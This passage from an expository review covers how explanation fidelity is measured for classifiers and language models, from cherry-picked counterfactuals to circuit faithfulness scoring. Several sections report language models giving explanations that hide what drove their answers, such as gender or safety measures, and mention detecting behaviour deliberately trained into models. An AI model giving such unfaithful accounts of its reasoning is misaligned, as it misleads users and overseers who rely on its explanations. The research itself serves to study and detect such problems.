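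Choosing among several true explanations can hide even more. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have altered the decision, and there are usually many. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender who tells a refused woman that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have been accepted if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, so it should have given the second explanation, which changes only one. The paper calls an explanation cherry-picked if it doesn't rank first by the provider's own criterion.

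To see whether an auditor would notice, Hinns and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a model that predicts income. In one test, the provider again claimed to prefer the fewest changes but secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An audit of the first ten cases found no sign of this, but an audit of the first hundred exposed it by finding eight cases where the provider had passed over a better explanation.

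That auditor could rerun the whole procedure. An auditor without the random settings used in the search may have to rely on average quality, which is a poor guide. Hinns and colleagues made 100 comparisons between searches that could change any feature and searches that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of them, the restricted search found explanations with fewer changes on average, because the software stops at the first solution it finds. The restriction usually didn't improve the average, so the number of changes is somewhat informative, but an auditor who sees one set of explanations can't tell much from it. Even an exact rerun can't show whether the provider tried other settings first and didn't report the results.

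Hinns and colleagues also review studies in which researchers deliberately manipulated explanations to make models look fairer while fidelity stayed high.

### False labels with supporting explanations

An unaltered explanation of a false decision gets a perfect explanation fidelity score, for the reason given earlier. Schneider and colleagues tested whether such explanations convince people. They recruited 200 Americans online and showed each of them 25 film reviews. Every review came with a "positive" or "negative" label, which was either the network's real decision or the opposite, and Grad-CAM highlights supporting that label. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the classification was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

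The analysis left out people who spent less than five seconds per question or gave the same answer every time. The remaining 140 participants gave 3,500 answers. Mean agreement was 3.74 for the network's real decisions and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but Schneider and colleagues call it minor in absolute terms. They conclude that false labels may often fool most individuals, although people can collectively detect them.

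A difference of 0.16 is tiny for a task that most adults can do without help. Because the network is 87% accurate, a reader who judged every review correctly and always answered 5 or 1 would average about 4.5 for the real decisions and 1.5 for the reversed ones, a difference of 3. The observed difference is about a twentieth of that. If the reader had always chosen the milder answers 4 and 2, the observed difference would still be only about a ninth of the reader's.

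The explanations may have persuaded people to accept labels that contradicted the reviews, or many participants may have skimmed the text and agreed by default. Skimming would also explain why the real decisions got only 3.74. The researchers had already excluded 30% of the participants, which suggests that attention was a problem. Participants accepted false labels almost as readily as real ones when both came with faithful highlights, but the study can't show that the highlights caused this because it had no group who saw labels without explanations.

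### Is the measure at fault?

A defender of fidelity scores could reply that people are misusing a sound measure. Eshbaugh similarly attributes the problem to a mismatch between what fidelity measures and how people interpret it.

The reply works well for the insurance costs. The R² of 0.92 correctly measured the surrogate's agreement with the network, and anyone interested in costs could have compared the surrogate with the actual costs instead. It also works for the film reviews, because an auditor with access to the model can check a reported decision by running the model once.

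It is less convincing for differences between groups. The evaluator chooses to average over everyone, and a reader who sees only the average can't recover the score for each group. In the bank example, even separate scores wouldn't help, because agreement is 95% for both men and women. The evaluator would also have to report the direction of the errors, so the fault lies partly in the measure.

Whether an incomplete explanation can have high fidelity and still mislead depends on the definition of fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues require a faithful explanation to leave out nothing important, so one that omits a second reason for refusal fails their test, though it passes the test that Zhong and colleagues use. A selected counterfactual is harder to catch because it is true, and scoring it alone can't reveal what the provider withheld. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators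 and industries agree in advance on how providers must generate and choose explanations, including the random settings. Such an agreement would prevent more selection than a better score could detect.

The reply also depends on people knowing the limits of what they are reading. Balagopalan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw explanations of a bad model became more likely to trust the model, even when it was clearly wrong. A lender that advertises a fidelity score should tell applicants that the score isn't evidence that their refusals were correct, because some will probably take it that way.

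## How is fidelity measured for language models?

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). They can explain an answer in sentences, but an evaluator can't subtract one sentence from another, so the explanation fidelity score doesn't directly apply to written explanations. Many widely used language models are also closed, meaning that outsiders can send text and read the replies but can't see the weights and internal calculations that a reference method such as Grad-CAM needs.

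### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers who can't look inside a closed model often study an open one and hope the findings carry over. Schneider and colleagues similarly used stand-ins for small text classifiers, but trained them on the classifiers' own decisions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how well findings transfer between eleven existing models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

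Their main test used BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions that each come with a short passage. Some companies reveal the probabilities that a closed model gave to its likeliest next tokens, which is enough to calculate the log-odds of the answer:

log-odds = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.1, the log-odds are 2.08. Zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a negative value means "no" is more likely. To find out which sentences influenced the answer, Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds, a procedure called leave-one-out removal. If deleting a sentence lowers the log-odds from 2.08 to 0.58, that sentence's attribution is 1.5.

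They compared each pair of models by r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a linear function of the other's explains. The median r² was 0.72 for the log-odds and 0.45 for the attributions. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the figure for attributions fell to 0.17. Random variation between runs can't account for the 0.45, because repeated runs gave an r² of at least 0.91. The measure is also lenient because it ignores scale and direction, so a stand-in whose attributions were all the right size but had the wrong sign would score 1.

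It is tempting to conclude that models agree on answers but not on reasons. Part of the gap, however, comes from pooling questions with different answers. Suppose two models answer every question correctly, with log-odds around 3 when the answer is "yes" and around −3 when it is "no". Half the answers are "yes", and the models' variation around those two values is unrelated and has a variance of 1. Their r² is 0.81, although neither model's confidence reveals anything about the other's once we know the correct answer. Attributions don't get this boost, because each one compares a model with itself on the same question. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the correct answer held fixed:

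| BoolQ questions | Median r² for log-odds | Median r² for attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "yes" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "no" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "Yes", and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "No", and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap nearly disappears when the correct answer is fixed, and it reverses when both models answer correctly. The reversal should be read with some caution because keeping only correct answers cuts off part of the range of log-odds, which by itself lowers r². Even the best r² for attributions in the table leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained, so an open model's attributions are usually a poor reference for a closed model's.

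Stand-in models do better on some questions than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple measure of word overlap and 29% for chance. On the rest, it was right 47% of the time. Selecting the questions on which Qwen was most confident didn't improve its accuracy. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, similarly found that when a model chose from a list of options, its confidence was a good guide to whether its answer was right, but not to whether its explanation was faithful.

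Attention weights gave the most misleading impression of agreement. Among the open models, the median r² between two models' average attention was 0.90, yet one model's attention typically explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. The link was nearly as weak on other data sets. An auditor who compared attention maps would therefore learn very little about which sentences mattered. Leave-one-out removal could be partly responsible for the weak link, because deleting one of two sentences with the same meaning may change nothing. This is probably not the whole explanation, because another internal signal did much better. The size of the shift that a deletion caused in one model's internal state explained 43% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, at least for sentences in the passage.

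### Predicting the answers to changed questions

Written explanations need a different test. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a reader of the explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions. The idea is older, but they were the first to apply it to free-text explanations. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, whether or not the original answer was right.

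Decision fidelity also involves predicting a decision from an explanation, but for the same input. An explanation can therefore score perfectly just by revealing the answer, as the code of full stops and commas did. Revealing the answer helps much less when the prediction is for a different input, because the answer may have changed.

Chen and colleagues had language models write several new questions for each explanation. People judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers excluded those where it didn't. The main score, precision, is the share of the remaining questions on which the model being explained gave the implied answer. A second score, generality, is higher when those questions are more varied. For example, the explanation "Humans do not consume meat" covers more cases than "Muslims do not consume pork".

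On yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. In one failure, GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it said no.

Precision is lower for bad explanations. It fell from 83% to 38% when Chen and colleagues made a model argue for the answer it had rejected. Precision also differs from plausibility. Across explanations of the same question, precision correlated with people's plausibility ratings at only about 0.02, although two people's ratings correlated at about 0.38. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against using human approval to measure faithfulness, and suggests that training a model to write explanations people like may not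 make the explanations more accurate.

Precision has an obvious gap, though. A reader might have predicted 80% of the answers without any explanation, especially if the new questions resemble the old one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, dealt with this by collecting two predictions, one without the explanation and one with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

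normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they gain 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the explanation scores 30%. A negative score means the explanation made predictions worse. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same before-and-after comparison for feature attributions put into words.

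Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven data sets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The changed questions came from the same data sets and differed from the originals in at most two features, so they described realistic cases. Five language models made the predictions. Every model's explanations helped on average, with normalised gains between 11% and 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a two-stage test with people as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

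Most of this gain doesn't require any special knowledge of the model. Mayne and colleagues swapped each explanation for one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The average gain for each family fell from 30–36% to 28–33%, a drop of only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But another model's guess at the reasons still produced about nine tenths of the gain, so a good score mostly shows that the model reasons in the way other models would predict.

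An average gain also hides explanations that mislead predictors. For each model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. Some errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have had a gain of only 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

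The choice of new questions matters as much here as the choice of neighbourhood does for LIME. If the questions are too distant from the original, the test measures the predictor's knowledge of other facts. Mayne and colleagues use Chen and colleagues' example of a model that explains why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation.

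### Reasons that an explanation leaves out

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, designed a score that identifies which reasons are missing from an explanation, which a gain of 30% doesn't show. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

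To turn this into a number, they measure how much a concept such as gender affects the answers:

effect = average over changed values of Σ P′(y) log (P′(y) / P(y))

P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is its probability after the change. The sum is zero if the change makes no difference. For the gender swap, it is 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74), or 0.42. The second number is the percentage of explanations that say the concept mattered, which is 0% for gender. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the sum and this percentage across all the concepts in a question.

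Matton and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave explanations that hid the influence of safety measures on their answers to questions about social bias. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answers. The score is a correlation, so it has the same weakness as the perturbation scores discussed earlier. An explanation that always credits every concept equally has no variation to correlate, so it gets no score.

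Mayne and colleagues object that changing one concept at a time misses how concepts combine, and that the procedure produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer records. These are fair criticisms of the score as an overall measure, but for finding a hidden reason, a single controlled change is easier to interpret than a pair of records that differ in two ways.

Both approaches require researchers to choose their questions in advance. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour. In their system, CHIVE, one language model flags a strange response by another, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b",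 the error appeared in 1 of 30. The evidence is the measured change, so it doesn't depend on whether the investigating model's theory is right.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write explanations like the ones CHIVE produced. On new cases, these models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their predictions were confident and specific but often wrong. The same explanation can therefore have a positive gain with one predictor and a negative gain with another, which is the same objection that Selbæk and Hammer raised to trained classifiers.

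Nearly all these tests use questions with a few fixed answers. If a model writes a summary, no explanation could let a reader predict it word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) suggests that an explanation is still useful if it narrows the possibilities, for example to summaries that mention the opening ceremony.

### Explainers trained on reference explanations

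A model can also learn to explain by imitation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran existing interpretability methods on a language model and trained "explainer" models on the results. Because these reference explanations are the training targets, the explainers also learn any errors in them.

One task was to describe patterns in a model's internal state. For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can break down into patterns that tend to appear with particular kinds of text. The reference descriptions came from Neuronpedia, an online library where language models write the descriptions. Li and colleagues scored the explainer's descriptions in two ways. First, a language model judged how similar they were to the reference. Second, another model, the simulator, used each description to predict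 where in a text the pattern would be active. The second score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100.

| Source of the descriptions | Similarity to the reference | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia (the reference) | 100 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain itself | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| Label of the most similar known pattern | 58.5 | 33.7 |

The reference scores 100 on similarity for the same reason that a reference explanation scores 1 on explanation fidelity. On the simulator score, which depends on the model's actual activity, the reference comes second to an explainer that learned from it.

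Li and colleagues then examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They traced 43.5% of these failures to vague or incorrect reference labels and about 27% to clear mistakes by the explainer. For example, one pattern was active on phrases such as "rather than". Its reference label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", but the explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts.

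An explainer can be more accurate than its training data when the errors are random. If a few labels are wrong in unrelated ways, the explainer learns what the majority have in common. But it also learns systematic errors, so an explainer trained on Grad-CAM's heatmaps of the network with the hidden strip would learn to highlight parts of the image that the network can't see, and would score well for doing so. The simulator score may also miss some errors that the explainer shares with its labels, because Li and colleagues used Neuronpedia's labels to train the simulator too.

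References are more reliable when they record the outcome of an experiment. In another task, the explainer had to predict whether a model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint such as "The answer is B". The researchers could find the correct prediction by removing the hint. Qwen3-8B matched the outcome exactly 83% of the time after training on its own behaviour, compared with 9% before training. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, reached 58%. Li and colleagues conclude that models have an advantage over other models in explaining their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a similar comparison using behaviour from real conversations, so the advantage may depend on the task. Success with hints may also not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by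 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

Even a correct reference can go out of date, because training a model to explain itself also changes its behaviour, while the training labels still describe the earlier model. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations. The trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour in 79% of these cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. An evaluator using the original labels as the reference would have marked those explanations wrong. The effect appeared only when training also kept the model close to its earlier behaviour; without that constraint, the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one.

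### Scoring a circuit

Some researchers want an explanation of the internal calculation itself, which none of the tests above provides. Their basic tool is activation patching. They run a model on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from the first run into the second, and observe how the output changes. Guo and colleagues measure the effect as follows:

effect = (patched output − second output) / (first output − second output)

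Suppose the first prompt is "Paris is the capital of", the second is "Rome is the capital of", and the output is the log-odds of "France" against "Italy". If the first run gives 3, the second −3 and the patched run 1.5, the effect is 4.5 / 6, or 0.75, which means the copied state moved the log-odds three quarters of the way from the second run's value to the first's.

To check whether a model's explanations draw on the same internal states as its answers, Guo and colleagues patched many positions in the network and compared the effects on the answer and the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 for the model whose explanations continued to match its behaviour and 0.53 for the one whose explanations didn't.

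A circuit is a subnetwork that is supposed to account for one kind of behaviour. To test it, researchers disable everything outside the circuit, usually by replacing those parts' outputs with average values or with values from another prompt. A common score has the same form as the patching formula:

circuit faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything disabled) / (full model's score − score with everything disabled)

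Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. The log-odds in favour of the correct name averaged 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit alone, or 87% of the full model's value.

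Such averages can hide large errors. If the full model scores 4 and 2 on two prompts and the circuit scores 2 and 4, both average 3, although the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt. A score can also exceed 1, because some parts of a network make the correct answer less likely, and disabling them raises the circuit's score. This is good if the researcher wants a circuit that performs the task well, but not if they want one that behaves like the model, which is what fidelity means.

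Circuits have the same problem with duplicates as the "dull" and "lifeless" classifiers. If either of two parts can do a job, a circuit that contains only one of them gets a perfect score while leaving out half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues found a version of this in GPT-2, where some heads took over when the heads that normally supplied the name were disabled. The whole network always scores 1, so scores are only worth comparing between circuits of similar size.

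Researchers have also scored new circuits by their overlap with published ones, using the published circuits as reference explanations. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) compared two fast methods of finding circuits. Both produced circuits that overlapped heavily with earlier ones, but one method's circuits were less faithful when tested with the rest of the network disabled. Overlap can remain high even when a circuit is missing a few connections that strongly affect the output. The researchers recommend measuring faithfulness instead.

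### Networks with known mechanisms

Overlap is a better measure when the reference circuit is known to be correct. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr* for this purpose. It compiles a short program, such as one that sorts a list or counts repeated tokens, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Because researchers know what each part does, they can count how many of the right parts a method finds and how many wrong ones it adds. They can also test a faithfulness score by checking whether it ranks the true circuit above others of the same size. The hand-built networks of Matuszek and colleagues offer the same advantage for molecules.

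Compiled weights are mostly zero and look very different from trained ones, so a method could do well on them by exploiting that tidiness. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test more realistic with *InterpBench*, a set of transformers that learn their weights through training but still have known circuits. During training, the researchers copy internal states between inputs and penalise the network unless its output changes as it would in the intended program. They also penalise any influence from parts outside the circuit. The resulting weights are more like those of an ordinary network, but a person still chose the mechanism, and it may be neater than what training produces without an imposed design.

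Karvonen and colleagues give a reason to take this worry seriously. They tested three tools that describe a language model's internal states in words. All three had helped researchers uncover behaviour deliberately trained into a model. In this test, a predictor had to judge whether an edit to a real prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of the tools made the predictor more accurate than it was with the conversation alone, and this held for predictors from three companies.

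Karvonen and colleagues suggest that implanted behaviour is easier to spot because it shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. The causes of ordinary behaviour are already in the prompt, and the predictor needs the link between cause and effect. One tool almost always described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but it linked them causally for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. They didn't allow the predictor to intervene on the model, since that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict, so their result doesn't show whether patching or circuits would have done better.
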